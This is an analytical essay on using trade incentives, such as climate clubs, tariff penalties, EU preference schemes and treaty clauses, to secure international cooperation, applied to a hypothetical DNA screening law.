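Countries refrain from imposing tariffs largely because they expect others to retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, argue that a promise not to retaliate is therefore not credible, since an outsider facing a penalty tariff does better by retaliating. They built a model to find out how much of the climate club would survive retaliation.

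The model has *N* identical countries that all trade with one another. With any one partner, a country gets *a* if it alone charges a tariff, *b* if neither does, *c* if both do, and *d* if only the partner does, where *a* > *b* > *c* > *d*. Each country also decides whether to contribute to a global public good. A contribution gives *β* to every country, including the contributor. A country that keeps its contribution gets *α* instead, which is more than *β*, so it gains *α* − *β* by free riding. Every country would still be better off if they all contributed, because *βN* is greater than *α*.

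Under linkage, members contribute, trade freely with one another and put tariffs on outsiders. If outsiders can't retaliate, the result depends on how the gain from free riding compares with two trade gains. A lone member gains (*a* − *b*)(*N* − 1) by charging tariffs on all other countries, and a lone outsider would gain (*b* − *d*)(*N* − 1) by joining and escaping the tariffs of all the others.

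| Game | Gain from free riding | Who joins |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Larger than both trade gains | Nobody |
| Chicken | Smaller than the gain from charging tariffs, larger than the gain from escaping them | Some countries |
| Coordination | Larger than the gain from charging tariffs, smaller than the gain from escaping them | Everybody or nobody |
| Cooperation | Smaller than both trade gains | Everybody |

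Nordhaus also found full, partial and empty clubs, but used a computer algorithm that picks out a stable group of members. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that a full club in those results could come from either a cooperation game, in which each government joins regardless of what it expects the others to do, or a coordination game, in which it joins only if it expects enough others to join. The difference matters in practice because, in a coordination game, a club that would benefit everyone may never start.

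If outsiders retaliate, only two of the four games remain. A lone member no longer profits from its tariffs, because every outsider returns them. This rules out the cooperation game, in which every country was certain to join. The value of free trade with everybody, compared with a tariff war against everybody, is (*b* − *c*)(*N* − 1). If a country gains more than this from free riding, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and linkage achieves nothing. If it gains less, the game is a coordination game.

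Suppose *k* other countries have joined. A country that joins them wins free trade with those *k* members but loses it with the *N* − 1 − *k* outsiders, and it gives up the gain from free riding. Joining pays if

(*b* − *c*)(2*k* − *N* + 1) > *α* − *β*

The two sides are equal at the tipping point, which is

*k* = (*N* − 1)/2 + (*α* − *β*)/(2(*b* − *c*))

Above this number of members, each remaining country does better by joining than by staying out. Under the formula, this tipping point is more than half of the other countries if free riding brings any gain. A government that thinks each of the others has an even chance of joining therefore does better by staying out.

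Barrett and Dannenberg set *N* at 5, *α* at 5, *β* at 2 and *c* at 0. If free trade with a partner is worth 3, the tipping point is 2 + 3/6, or 2.5 other members, so a country gains by joining once three others have joined. If free trade is worth only 1, the tipping point is 2 + 3/2, or 3.5, so a country gains by joining only if all four others have joined. These are the payoffs when free trade is worth 3:

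| Other countries in the linked agreement | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from joining | 2 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 22 |
| Payoff from staying out | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 |

For example, a country that joins three others gets 8 from the four members' contributions and 9 from free trade with three partners, for a total of 17. If it stays out, it keeps 5, gets 6 from the three members' contributions and 3 from free trade with the one other outsider, for a total of 14.

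If all five countries join, each gets 22, and if none do, each gets 17. If four join, the members get 17 each and the outsider gets 13, an average of 16.2, which is lower than with no club. When a club stops just short of full membership, the trade lost can outweigh the benefits of the public good it supplies.

Despite this danger, there is a reason to penalize countries with higher tariffs rather than reward them with lower ones. Barrett and Dannenberg note that most tariffs are already low, so a country would gain much less from a further cut than it would lose from a large increase. Penalties are thus the most effective form of linkage, but also the most likely to provoke retaliation.

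### The tipping point in the laboratory

Barrett and Dannenberg tested the model on students at two German universities. Each of their four main treatments had 20 groups of five. In 25 rounds divided into five phases, the students handed in red or black cards for money, without any mention of trade or public goods. All groups played the unlinked game in the first phase. Before each later phase, they voted on whether to switch to the linked game.

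Under the unilateral rule, a single vote switched the whole group to the linked game, and everyone remained free to contribute or not. Under the multilateral rule, the group switched only if three of the five players voted for it, or four where free trade was worth less, and those who voted for linkage then had to contribute for the whole phase. The multilateral rule works like a treaty that takes effect once enough countries have joined.

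| Voting rule and value of free trade | Groups that tried linkage | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral, 3 | 19 of 20 | 15 coordinated well, 4 failed |
| Multilateral, 3 | 19 of 20 | Almost all coordinated well |
| Unilateral, 1 | 20 of 20 | Fewer than half coordinated |
| Multilateral, 1 | 15 of 20 | All that tried it coordinated |

The multilateral groups were slower to try linkage. Where free trade was worth 1, only 40% of them chose it at the first opportunity, while every unilateral group did. But waiting did little lasting damage, because groups that waited often tried linkage later. After a failed attempt, unilateral groups kept failing or gave up on linkage in 15 of 18 cases. Overall, students earned more under the multilateral rule where free trade was worth 1, and the rule made no significant difference where free trade was worth 3.

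A third rule, which required a majority vote but did not oblige anyone to contribute afterwards, did no better than the unilateral rule. In the published version, *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2022) conclude that success requires both a majority and a commitment by that majority. A declaration would probably achieve little if many governments favoured tying trade to a safety law but none accepted an obligation.

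In some respects, the experiment made linkage easier than it would be in practice. The students were all in the same position and could see exactly who had contributed, and the software enforced the multilateral groups' commitments. Governments would find it harder to monitor one another and to bind themselves. But the students couldn't talk to one another, while diplomats can spend years finding out who is prepared to join before anyone signs.

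### When tying the issues together blocks cooperation

A rule that countries may cooperate on trade only if they also cooperate on safety goes further than a penalty on outsiders. Conconi and Perroni (2002), in *Issue linkage and issue tie-in in multilateral negotiations*, show that such a rule can backfire. They distinguish linkage, where countries may exchange concessions across issues, from tie-in, where any agreement must cover all the issues. Their model has three countries that trade with one another and are affected by the same pollution.

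Suppose there are three countries, A, B and C, and A refuses to cooperate on anything. Under a tie-in rule, B and C can have both a trade agreement and a pollution agreement with each other, or neither. They will keep both if they prefer that to having neither. A then faces their tariffs but benefits from their pollution cuts, and may be better off than if it had joined.

Without the tie-in rule, B and C might keep their trade agreement but drop the pollution agreement if pollution cuts are expensive and poor value without A. A would then face both their tariffs and their pollution. Foreseeing this, A might cooperate on everything from the start. The rule removes this deterrent, so a worldwide agreement that would have held without the rule collapses.

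Tie-in is more likely to help when environmental stakes are small compared with trade, and when the other countries would keep cooperating on pollution if one country left. Tie-in then prevents a country from staying in the trade agreement while skipping the pollution agreement and letting the others clean up. Its value for a safety rule therefore depends largely on whether the remaining members would keep the rule if one country left. They would probably keep DNA screening, but they might well abandon a ban on a profitable technology if a large competitor refused to adopt it, so tie-in is riskier for that kind of ban.

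Linking two agreements can also reduce membership in the one used as the incentive. In Carraro and Marchiori's model, countries vote on whether to link an agreement on a public good, such as the environment, to one whose benefits go mostly to members, such as joint research. Suppose 90 countries would join a separate research agreement and 10 a separate environmental one, while 50 would join a combined agreement. Linkage would add 40 countries to the environmental agreement but remove 40 from the research agreement, so countries may vote against it even though it would increase cooperation on the public good.

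Eichner and Pethig (2015) model a climate agreement whose members threaten to embargo free riders. The model has two groups of countries, which differ in their demand for fuel and in the climate damage they suffer. They find that the embargo may be unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive. In some cases it would hold a global agreement together, but the threat is not credible because members would not want to carry it out. Payments between members can make the threat credible in some of these cases.

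Nordhaus left such payments out of the climate club because they can lead to endless bargaining. If three countries share a gain of 300 equally, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, and any new division can be overturned in the same way. The ozone treaty used both payments and trade penalties.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth's surface from ultraviolet radiation. The main ones at the time were chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foams. The ozone layer protects every country, including those that stay out of the treaty, so the treaty had the usual free-rider problem.

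The ozone treaty discouraged countries from staying out partly by banning trade with non-members. From 1990, members could not import CFCs from non-members. Later they also stopped exporting CFCs to them and buying products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid the ban by showing that it complied with the treaty's controls anyway. The ban also stopped CFC factories from moving to a non-member country and selling back to members.

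The treaty could enter into force only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986, had ratified it. Barrett and Dannenberg interpret this threshold as a way to get past the tipping point. Once the largest markets had joined, a country outside the treaty that wanted to make or use CFCs had few countries left to trade with. According to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*, the treaty started with 46 countries, including all the major producers, and reached universal ratification in 2009.

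Universal membership does not prove that the trade ban worked, because growing evidence of the ozone hole also gave countries more reason to join, and they might have done so at similar times without influencing one another. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, tried to separate these explanations by modelling ratification as a game in which membership becomes more attractive over time and each country's decision can speed up or delay the others'. He then fitted the model to the dates on which countries ratified. According to Barrett and Dannenberg, the results show that, because of the trade restriction, early members caused others to join.

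This is the best evidence that a treaty of this kind can pass a tipping point. But it relies on a model to infer influence from the dates when countries joined, and many poorer countries joined in the same years that funding for them arrived, so the money may also explain why they joined.

India and China, which expected to need many more refrigerators, at first stayed out of the treaty. They argued that rich countries had released most of the CFCs already in the atmosphere and should pay for the change. The original treaty gave developing countries with low consumption ten extra years to comply, but no reliable source of funds. In 1990 the members agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' additional costs of giving up the chemicals. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, plus $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

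The fund made it affordable for developing countries to join the treaty rather than stay out and bear the expense of the trade ban. These countries have half the seats on the fund's executive committee, so they help decide what counts as a cost and which projects receive money. With the ban alone, India and China might have built up a CFC industry to supply their own large markets and other countries outside the treaty.

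Other features made the problem unusually easy to solve. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, produced about a quarter. Governments could monitor a few dozen factories far more easily than millions of users. The same companies could expect to sell the replacements, so a worldwide ban would create a new market for them as well as end an old one.

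Not all of these replacements were available when governments signed the treaty. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2021) finds that the treaty's restrictions on CFCs led to a substantial increase in research and innovation on alternatives. A binding rule can thus lower the cost of complying with it, but only if researchers can find a substitute. People could still keep food cold without CFCs, but a dangerous capability may have no substitute if the capability itself is what buyers want.

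The United States, the largest economy, also had little reason to free ride. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $1.4 trillion even if it acted alone, mainly by preventing skin cancer. In the terms of Barrett and Dannenberg's model, *β* was larger than *α* for the United States, so it faced no dilemma. The trade ban only had to bring in countries with more to lose, so the ozone treaty is less informative about a case where every major power would prefer to leave the cost to others.

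Some producers violated the ozone treaty even after every country had joined. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising for several years, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the findings became public and the Chinese authorities acted. Air samples from distant monitoring stations had revealed illegal production that was missing from national reports. No similar instrument can detect a DNA company that has stopped checking its orders.

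### The European Union's carbon border levy

The European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism is the closest existing policy to a climate club, although it is the kind of carbon duty Nordhaus rejected. It covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers began reporting emissions in October 2023, and charges began in January 2026. Importers must buy certificates at a price based on that of the Union's own emission permits. The share of emissions charged starts small and rises to 100% in 2034, as European producers lose their free permits.

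The levy gives exporting countries an incentive to price carbon, because importers can deduct from it any carbon price already paid in the country of origin. Suppose making a tonne of steel releases two tonnes of carbon dioxide and the European carbon price is €80 a tonne. When the levy applies in full, the importer owes €160. If the exporting country has already charged its steelmaker €30 for each tonne of carbon dioxide, the importer owes €100 and the other €60 goes to the exporting country's treasury.

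The incentive is strongest for countries that depend on the European market. A country that exports a tenth of its steel to Europe would have to tax all of its steel to keep the revenue on that tenth. It could instead leave its laws unchanged and supply Europe from its cleanest mills while the others sell elsewhere.

Turkey is probably the clearest case of the EU's border levy helping to change a national law. It sends about two-fifths of its exports to the EU, and exporters' fear of the levy was a prominent reason for its climate law of July 2025, which provides for a national emissions trading system. China extended its national carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025, Brazil passed a carbon market law in December 2024, and India set emissions targets for several heavy industries under a new credit trading scheme. Britain plans its own border levy and has agreed to work towards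 linking its carbon market with the EU's.

The levy does not explain all of this. China had planned for years to add heavy industry to its carbon market, and Brazil's legislators had long debated creating one. Some of the new systems may also do little to cut emissions. China at first gave the newly included firms enough free permits to cover their emissions, so including them improved reporting but put little pressure on them to pollute less. The deduction partly guards against this, because importers can deduct only a carbon price that someone has actually paid.

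The European Union argues that it charges foreign producers only what it charges its own, and that without the levy, factories would move to countries with weaker rules. India and other developing countries reply that the levy makes poorer countries pay for a problem that richer ones mostly caused, and they object that Europe keeps the revenue. The Montreal Protocol's members answered a similar complaint with the Multilateral Fund, but the levy came with no comparable fund for the exporters that pay it.

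India's commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, said India would retaliate against the levy, and China's commerce ministry warned at the start of the charging phase that it would take necessary measures. Russia opened a dispute at the WTO in May 2025. The United States sought special treatment, and in a joint statement that August the European Commission promised to work on further flexibility in applying the levy.

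Such threats have worked before. In 2012 the European Union tried to make foreign airlines buy permits for their flights to and from Europe. China held up orders for Airbus aircraft, and the United States passed a law allowing its government to forbid American airlines to take part. The Union suspended the charge on long-distance flights before the end of the year. The border levy may be easier to defend because it puts less at stake in any one industry and gives foreign governments a way to keep the money. But concessions to one large partner can spread to others. In the trade agreement it concluded with the Union in January 2026, India secured an assurance of any flexibility on the levy that the Union granted to another country.

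## Tariff cuts in return for ratifying and applying treaties

A government can attach conditions to a trade preference more easily than to an ordinary tariff, because it was never obliged to grant the preference. *ECDPM's EU trade policies*, an analysis from a think tank on European development policy, points out that suspending a negotiated trade agreement can do great harm to the European Union as well as to its partner. The Union grants its preferences for developing countries unilaterally, so it can offer and remove them with less harm to itself. Removing them still hurts European importers, who share the tariff savings with foreign exporters.

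### Three levels of preference

The Union's Generalised Scheme of Preferences (GSP) dates from 1971 and now has three levels. The figures below come from the European Commission's *Joint Report on the Generalised Scheme of Preferences* (2026), which covers 2023 to 2025.

| Level | Who receives it | Tariff benefit | Ratification required | EU imports using it in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GSP | 11 low- and lower-middle-income countries | Lower or zero duties on 66% of product lines | None | €17.4 billion |
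| GSP+ | 8 such countries with a narrow range of exports | Zero duties on the same 66% | All listed conventions | €11.5 billion |
| Everything But Arms | 46 countries, nearly all of them on the United Nations list of least developed countries | Zero duties on everything except arms and ammunition | None | €30.6 billion |

Clothing accounts for 59% of this trade. The Union's ordinary duty on most clothing is 12%, so an importer normally pays €12 on €100 worth of shirts. Standard GSP cuts that duty by a fifth, to €9.60, and GSP+ removes it entirely. For a country that depends on clothing exports, the reward for ratifying is therefore a further saving of €9.60 in duty on every €100 of such goods.

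The poorest countries already get zero duties without ratifying anything, so GSP+ offers them no extra reward. But a country that leaves the least-developed list drops to Standard GSP after a three-year transition unless it qualifies for GSP+. The Commission estimates that if all current Everything But Arms countries dropped to Standard GSP, their tariff savings would fall from about €3.3 billion a year to €0.75 billion.

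Bangladesh, whose exporters use the scheme more than any other country's, was due to leave the list in 2026. The Union has dropped a cap on a country's share of GSP imports that would have kept Bangladesh out of GSP+. Bangladesh has already ratified every listed convention, so the Union's leverage will depend on whether it insists that Bangladesh apply them.

### India's case and the limits on discrimination

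The Union can offer these tariffs only because of the Enabling Clause, the 1979 exception to the most-favoured-nation rule. The clause requires preferences for developing countries to be non-discriminatory, and in 2002 India brought a WTO case that depended on the meaning of "non-discriminatory". The Union was then giving duty-free access to twelve countries as a reward for fighting the drug trade. It had added Pakistan that January, a few months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Indian textile exporters had to pay duties that their Pakistani competitors did not.

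India won before a WTO panel in December 2003 and again on appeal in April 2004, though the appeal judges read the clause less strictly than the panel had. Van der Loo (2022), in *The Commission proposal on reforming the Generalised Scheme of Tariff Preferences*, summarises their tests. A donor may treat developing countries differently, but it must use clear criteria, offer the same treatment to all countries in a similar situation, and show a clear link between the preference and a development objective. The drug scheme failed largely because no other country could apply to join its list. The Union replaced it in 2005 with GSP+, which any country that meets the published conditions may request.

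A tariff cut for countries with a DNA screening law could easily pass the first two tests. The third is harder to pass, because screening mostly protects the rest of the world. A donor could argue that epidemics also ruin poor economies, but WTO judges have never ruled on such an argument. The clause also covers only preferences for developing countries, so it can't be used to reward a rich country for adopting the law.

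### How a country obtains GSP+ and loses it

New rules apply from 1 January 2027 to the end of 2036. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on applying a generalised scheme of tariff preferences* (2026) sets out the route into GSP+:

1. The country must depend on a narrow range of exports. Its seven largest product sections must make up more than 75% of its GSP exports to the Union, averaged over three years.
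2. It must have ratified all 32 listed conventions, without reservations that defeat their purpose. The Commission must also have found no serious failure to apply any of them.
3. It must submit a plan of action with time frames and the institutions responsible. The plan becomes public once the country enters GSP+.
4. It must promise to remain in the conventions, apply them, report to their monitoring bodies and cooperate with the Union's own reviews.
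5. The Commission then decides, and Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, normally have two months to object.

Members must also apply the conventions in export processing zones, where governments sometimes relax labour law to attract factories. The eight current members keep their status until the end of 2028 but must reapply, with a plan, to keep it after that.

The Commission will review each country in three-year cycles, with at least one visit per cycle. Unions and campaign groups can file complaints. The Commission also relies heavily on the findings of the conventions' monitoring bodies. This reliance works less well for environmental agreements, which, Van der Loo notes, often have no systematic monitoring or depend on voluntary reports.

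Withdrawal can follow any of three procedures.

| | Breach of GSP+ promises | Serious and systematic violations, any level | Urgent procedure for exceptionally grave violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period for replies or monitoring | Up to 3 months | 6 months | 2 months |
| Further time for a decision | 3 months | 6 months | 5 months |
| Delay before duties return | 6 months | 6 months | 1 month |
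| Longest total | About 12 months | About 18 months | About 8 months |

In the first procedure, the country must prove that it has kept its promises. The second used to cover only the human rights and labour conventions, but from 2027 it will cover all 32 conventions. The delays give a government time to change course. The urgent procedure is new, but eight months would still be far too slow to stop a dangerous experiment, so a tariff preference of this kind is better suited to building a safety system than to handling an emergency.

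### What is on the list of conventions

The list has 32 treaties, up from 27 on the previous list: nine on human rights, ten on labour, eight on the environment, and five on drugs, corruption and organised crime. The five additions cover disability rights, children in armed conflict, labour inspection, consultation between governments, employers and workers, and organised crime. The Paris Agreement on climate change replaces the Kyoto Protocol.

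A few of these treaties address global risks, including the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, the Paris Agreement and its parent climate convention. The Cartagena Protocol, also on the list, covers living genetically modified organisms that cross borders, a subject only distantly related to laboratory security. The list contains no treaty on nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. In the name "Everything But Arms", "arms" refers only to the goods that the Union will not admit duty-free. The Union pursues its weapons policy through a clause in its negotiated agreements.

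Adding the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to the GSP+ list would shut out Pakistan, the scheme's largest user, which has nuclear weapons and has never joined the treaty. The conventions on biological and chemical weapons would be easier to add. All eight GSP+ countries already belong to both, so the Union would gain no new ratifications, but it could press for the national laws the conventions require. DNA screening presents a more basic difficulty because GSP+ takes its standards, and most of its monitoring, from existing treaties, and there is no treaty on screening yet.

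### The condition on taking back migrants

In 2021 the Commission proposed that a country could also lose its preferences for failing to take back citizens who were in the Union illegally. Van der Loo calls the proposal unexpected because neither of the reform's two preparatory studies had discussed it. The Commission argued that cooperation on returns would help countries of origin by preventing a constant drain of their active population. Parliament's trade committee rejected the idea in May 2022. According to the European Parliament's *Review of the Generalised Scheme of Preferences (GSP) Regulation*, the two sides reached a compromise only in December 2025, after extending the old rules.

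The compromise keeps the condition but makes it slow to use. The Commission must first find under the Union's visa rules that a country is not cooperating and propose visa restrictions. It must then hold talks for at least 12 months, assess whether withdrawing the tariff cuts would be proportionate, and publish its conclusions. The condition does not apply to Everything But Arms countries until 2029.

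The condition on returning migrants could weaken the others. The Union now uses the same tariff cut to enforce 32 conventions and the return of migrants, so a country that loses the cut over migrants no longer has a tariff incentive to inspect its factories. The condition may also be open to challenge under the 2004 ruling, because returns more clearly serve European governments than meet a development need of the country that takes the migrants back.

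### Ratification, and what follows it

GSP+ seems to have prompted few ratifications of human rights treaties. *Impact of European Union Tariff Preferences on International Human Rights Treaties* (Máčaj, 2022) compares when 23 current and former members ratified these treaties with when they joined the scheme. Nearly two-thirds of the countries had met every requirement long before joining. Of 180 ratifications the scheme required, Máčaj links only 11 to the prospect of joining. Three of those were Pakistan's, and five were of the convention against apartheid, a system South Africa had already abolished.

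Máčaj did not examine the labour conventions, where the scheme may have had more effect. El Salvador ratified two conventions on trade unions in 2006 to keep its GSP+ status. When its supreme court found one of them incompatible with the constitution, the Commission opened an investigation, and El Salvador amended the constitution in 2009. The Union never had to withdraw the tariff cuts, so a count of withdrawals leaves out cases like this one.

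There is less evidence that countries apply the treaties they ratify. According to the Commission's 2026 report, all eight GSP+ countries kept every ratification and entered no new reservations. Several passed laws on domestic violence or child protection, and Mongolia added questions on forced labour to a national survey. But the report also finds that enforcement of labour law remains uneven, inspectorates lack capacity, and reports of torture and limits on trade unions persist. Countries also often lag in implementing ambitious environmental commitments. This suggests that much of the compliance is formal, though economic crises in Bolivia and Sri Lanka and natural disasters in several countries also reduced governments' capacity to act.

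The Commission is reporting on its own scheme, and it has no comparison group to show what these countries would have done without GSP+. Van der Loo accepts that the scheme has had a limited positive effect but says causation is difficult to prove. One study he cites found that GSP+ countries report more fully to the human rights and labour bodies. But countries that apply for GSP+ may already have been readier to report.

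The closest controlled evidence concerns trade agreements. Using data on more than 180 countries, Manchin and Santi (2022) compared countries whose agreements contained provisions on labour, the environment or civil rights with a weighted mix of other countries that had previously followed a similar path. They found no consistent improvement in the corresponding outcomes. This result does not show whether GSP+ works, because the Union can withdraw GSP+ benefits on its own. It does weaken the Commission's before-and-after accounts, because laws on domestic violence and child labour have also been spreading in many countries without such an incentive.

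### Sri Lanka, Cambodia and Pakistan

The Union has withdrawn preferences from only four countries: Myanmar in 1997, Belarus in 2007, Sri Lanka in 2010 and Cambodia in 2020. According to Van der Loo, the European Parliament has urged the Commission at least 11 times to consider withdrawal.

Sri Lanka lost GSP+ after a Commission investigation found that it was not applying the conventions on civil rights, torture and children. The Commission had opened the investigation in the last phase of the country's civil war. The Union offered to delay the withdrawal if the government committed in writing to a list of reforms, including changes to its emergency and anti-terrorism laws. The government refused and called the demands interference in its internal affairs. Exports worth about €1.2 billion a year, mostly clothing, moved from zero duty to the Standard GSP rate. Sri Lanka's total clothing exports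 still grew in 2011.

The reforms came only after voters removed President Mahinda Rajapaksa in January 2015. The new government strengthened independent oversight bodies and sought to regain GSP+, which the Union restored in 2017. Losing the preference may have reduced Rajapaksa's support, but Sri Lankans had many other reasons to vote him out. In 2021 the European Parliament was again asking the Commission to consider withdrawing the preference.

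Cambodia's supreme court dissolved the main opposition party in November 2017. The Union demanded that the government restore political freedoms and respect labour rights, and in August 2020 it ended duty-free treatment for some clothing and footwear, all travel goods, and sugar. These products made up about a fifth of Cambodia's exports to the Union, worth about €1 billion a year. The government did not comply, and in 2023 a court sentenced the dissolved party's leader, Kem Sokha, to 27 years and the authorities kept the strongest remaining opposition party out of that year's election. The European Parliament and Council have kept the withdrawal in the new regulation.

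The penalty was also mild. European imports from Cambodia that used the preferences were worth €4.17 billion in 2019 and €4.21 billion in 2024. Exports might have grown faster without the withdrawal, but a government that saw those figures would have felt little pressure to readmit its opponents.

Pakistan has kept GSP+ since receiving it in 2014, although it resumed executions that December and still has the death penalty for blasphemy. In April 2021 the European Parliament voted by a huge majority for an immediate review of Pakistan's status. Yet Pakistan can point to more legal change than most members. It ratified two major human rights covenants and the torture convention between 2008 and 2010, then withdrew most of its sweeping reservations in 2011. The European Commission also credits it with reducing the scope of the death penalty and adopting rules to apply a law against torture.

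European interests probably explain part of the difference. Pakistan is a nuclear-armed neighbour of Afghanistan, and its exporters sent €7.1 billion of goods to the Union under GSP+ in 2024, nearly five times as much as Sri Lanka's. After the floods of 2010, European leaders promised Pakistan better market access, and the Union then loosened the entry rules enough for Pakistan to qualify. But Pakistan also negotiated and made partial reforms, while Sri Lanka and Cambodia openly refused. The Commission treats withdrawal as a last resort for governments that will not engage. That policy alone could have produced the same three decisions, so comparing the three countries cannot show whether European interests also mattered.

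The result looks arbitrary to the governments concerned either way. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that some countries seemed to be on notice while others feared no consequence for abuses, and it called for clear public benchmarks. The new plans of action could provide these benchmarks if the Commission holds countries to their own deadlines. Máčaj observes that the Union's own members apply some of the same standards inconsistently, which gives the states under review a further grievance.

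A penalty deters much less when it is uncertain. In the first example, applying a screening law costs a country $10 million a year, brings it $1 million, and earns it a tariff cut worth $12 million. If the country could pass the law at no expense and then ignore it, it would save a net $9 million and lose the tariff cut only if the Union acted. Applying the law is therefore better for the country only if it thinks the chance of withdrawal is above three in four. There have been four withdrawals in about thirty years, so few governments would put the chance that high.

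### Who bears the loss

The political scientist Clara Portela, cited by Van der Loo, argues that withdrawing tariff cuts can hurt workers and exporters more than the governments or armed groups responsible for abuses, and can even make human rights worse. The withdrawal from Myanmar over forced labour mostly hurt the textile industry, which had no connection to the forced labour or to the authorities. Garment workers are mainly young women with few other sources of income.

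Defenders of withdrawing preferences reply that exporters are useful because they have something to lose and can lobby ministers. Davis found this in farm trade, where manufacturers pressed their governments for a deal. Such lobbying works only if the government listens to exporters, and it will probably fail where rulers think they would lose power by making the reform. Legalising an opposition party may threaten a ruler's hold on office, but changing a labour inspection law seldom does. Most safety laws are more like the labour law, so a preference might secure them more easily than free elections in Cambodia.

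Workers sometimes support penalties that would affect them. After Myanmar's army seized power in 2021, the country's largest union confederation called for comprehensive economic sanctions, but the European Union left Myanmar's tariff preferences in place.

The Union has tried to limit the harm by choosing which products lose their preferences. In Cambodia it spared bicycles and higher-value garments, which need more training and investment. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have allowed it to consider the social and economic effects of a withdrawal, and the final regulation requires it to analyse them. The Union still cannot withdraw a preference from one offending company while keeping it for the others. Sparing some products protects workers but reduces the pressure on the government, and Cambodia's steady exports suggest that both happened to some extent.

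The Union pairs the scheme with assistance for governments that are willing to comply but have too few inspectors. From 2019 to 2024, the International Labour Organization ran one such project, which helped seven countries apply the basic labour conventions. It had about €6 million, a small sum compared with the value of the trade at stake.

### The American schemes

The United States has attached conditions to its tariff preferences since the 1970s, but these serve American business as well as foreign workers. Its GSP criteria included whether countries protected workers' rights, protected American patents and gave American firms access to their markets. The United States removed India from the programme in 2019 in a dispute over market access. The programme has not been in force since the start of 2021. Jović, in *The Trade–Development Nexus in a Geopolitical Era*, describes it as still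 awaiting renewal, and reports of the trade extensions that Congress passed in September 2026 mention only programmes for Africa and Haiti.

The African Growth and Opportunity Act (AGOA), passed in 2000 and still in force, gives eligible countries in sub-Saharan Africa duty-free access to the American market. Because it favours one region, it does not fit the Enabling Clause, and the United States had to obtain a WTO waiver for it. The president decides each year which countries qualify, on criteria that include the rule of law, workers' rights, human rights and the removal of barriers to American trade. The president can therefore act much faster than the Commission and has fewer obligations to explain the decision.

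Ethiopia lost its US trade preferences under AGOA in January 2022 over abuses in the Tigray war, but kept its access to the European Union's Everything But Arms scheme. Foreign clothing companies cut back or left, and workers lost their jobs. The government signed a peace agreement that November, though the fighting influenced that decision more than any tariff did. Ethiopia had still not regained AGOA access in September 2026, when allAfrica's *Ethiopia* (2026) called its prospects uncertain. If peace does not restore the preferences, other governments have less reason to think that reform would.

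Rwanda lost some AGOA benefits over a commercial dispute. It had raised duties on imported second-hand clothes to help its own industry, and after American exporters complained, the United States suspended the benefits for Rwandan clothing in 2018. African governments that see such cases can reasonably doubt that the conditions are meant to benefit their citizens.

Unlike Everything But Arms, AGOA has expiry dates, which weaken it further. Congress let the law lapse in September 2025 and renewed it for only one year the following February, as allAfrica (2026) reported. On 1 September 2026 the House of Representatives approved an extension to 31 December 2028 by 370 votes to 48, with no substantive change to the conditions. President Trump signed it that month, according to Law360's *US Extends Trade Programs With African Countries, Haiti*. Elimian (2026), in *US-Africa trade pact extended*,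 called it an interim win for African governments. Factories take years to repay their investors, so a preference that may expire in two years attracts little investment, and a government that expects to lose it anyway will change few laws to keep it.

African exporters can also turn to China, which now offers duty-free access to the 53 African countries with which it has diplomatic relations. Its main condition is so that they do not recognise Taiwan, and it does not require them to ratify labour or human rights conventions. China does not yet replace Europe or America as a market for clothing, but the more African countries can sell there, the less they would lose by refusing Western conditions.

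## Enforceable and unenforceable promises inside trade agreements

A government has less freedom to set conditions in a trade agreement than in a tariff preference, because its partner is also opening its market and can ask for something in return. Most modern trade agreements still include promises on labour, the environment or human rights. The value of such a promise depends largely on what the other side may do if a government breaks it.

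Suppose two countries promise in a trade agreement to screen DNA orders, and one of them stops. If the promise falls under an essential element clause, the other country can decide for itself that the clause was breached, suspend the agreement and bring back its tariffs. If the promise is open to dispute settlement, the other country must first convince a panel of arbitrators, and it can withdraw trade benefits only if the offender ignores the ruling. If the promise is open only to consultation, the other country can demand talks and perhaps a report from outside experts, but it cannot raise tariffs in response. The European Union usually puts its labour and environmental promises in a "trade and sustainable development" chapter, and most of these chapters allow only consultation and expert reports.

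### Suspension after a serious breach

The right to suspend comes from Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work. If one party commits a "material breach", the other may suspend or end the treaty in whole or in part. A breach is material if it violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. Without an essential element clause, a government could plausibly argue that torturing prisoners has nothing to do with the purpose of a tariff agreement.

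In the 1970s, the European Community, the Union's predecessor, wanted to stop helping Idi Amin's government in Uganda. Its treaty with African, Caribbean and Pacific countries had no human rights clause and gave it no clear legal ground to do so. By the mid-1990s it was routinely adding such clauses to its agreements, including its 1995 cooperation agreement with Mercosur, the South American trade bloc (World Trade Institute, *EC - Mercosur Cooperation Agreement*, 1995). Portugal challenged the legal basis of a similar agreement with India. The Court of Justice upheld that agreement in 1996 and observed that the human rights clause could be an important factor in exercising the right to suspend it.

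Since then the Union has opened formal consultations under these clauses roughly two dozen times, nearly always with African, Caribbean or Pacific governments and usually after a coup or a disputed election. When it took measures, it mostly cut aid and left trade alone. It came closest to using the clause against trade in September 2025, when the European Commission proposed suspending trade concessions to Israel over the war in Gaza. The proposal would have put duties of about €227 million a year on Israeli exports, but it had not won the required majority of member governments by the end of that year.

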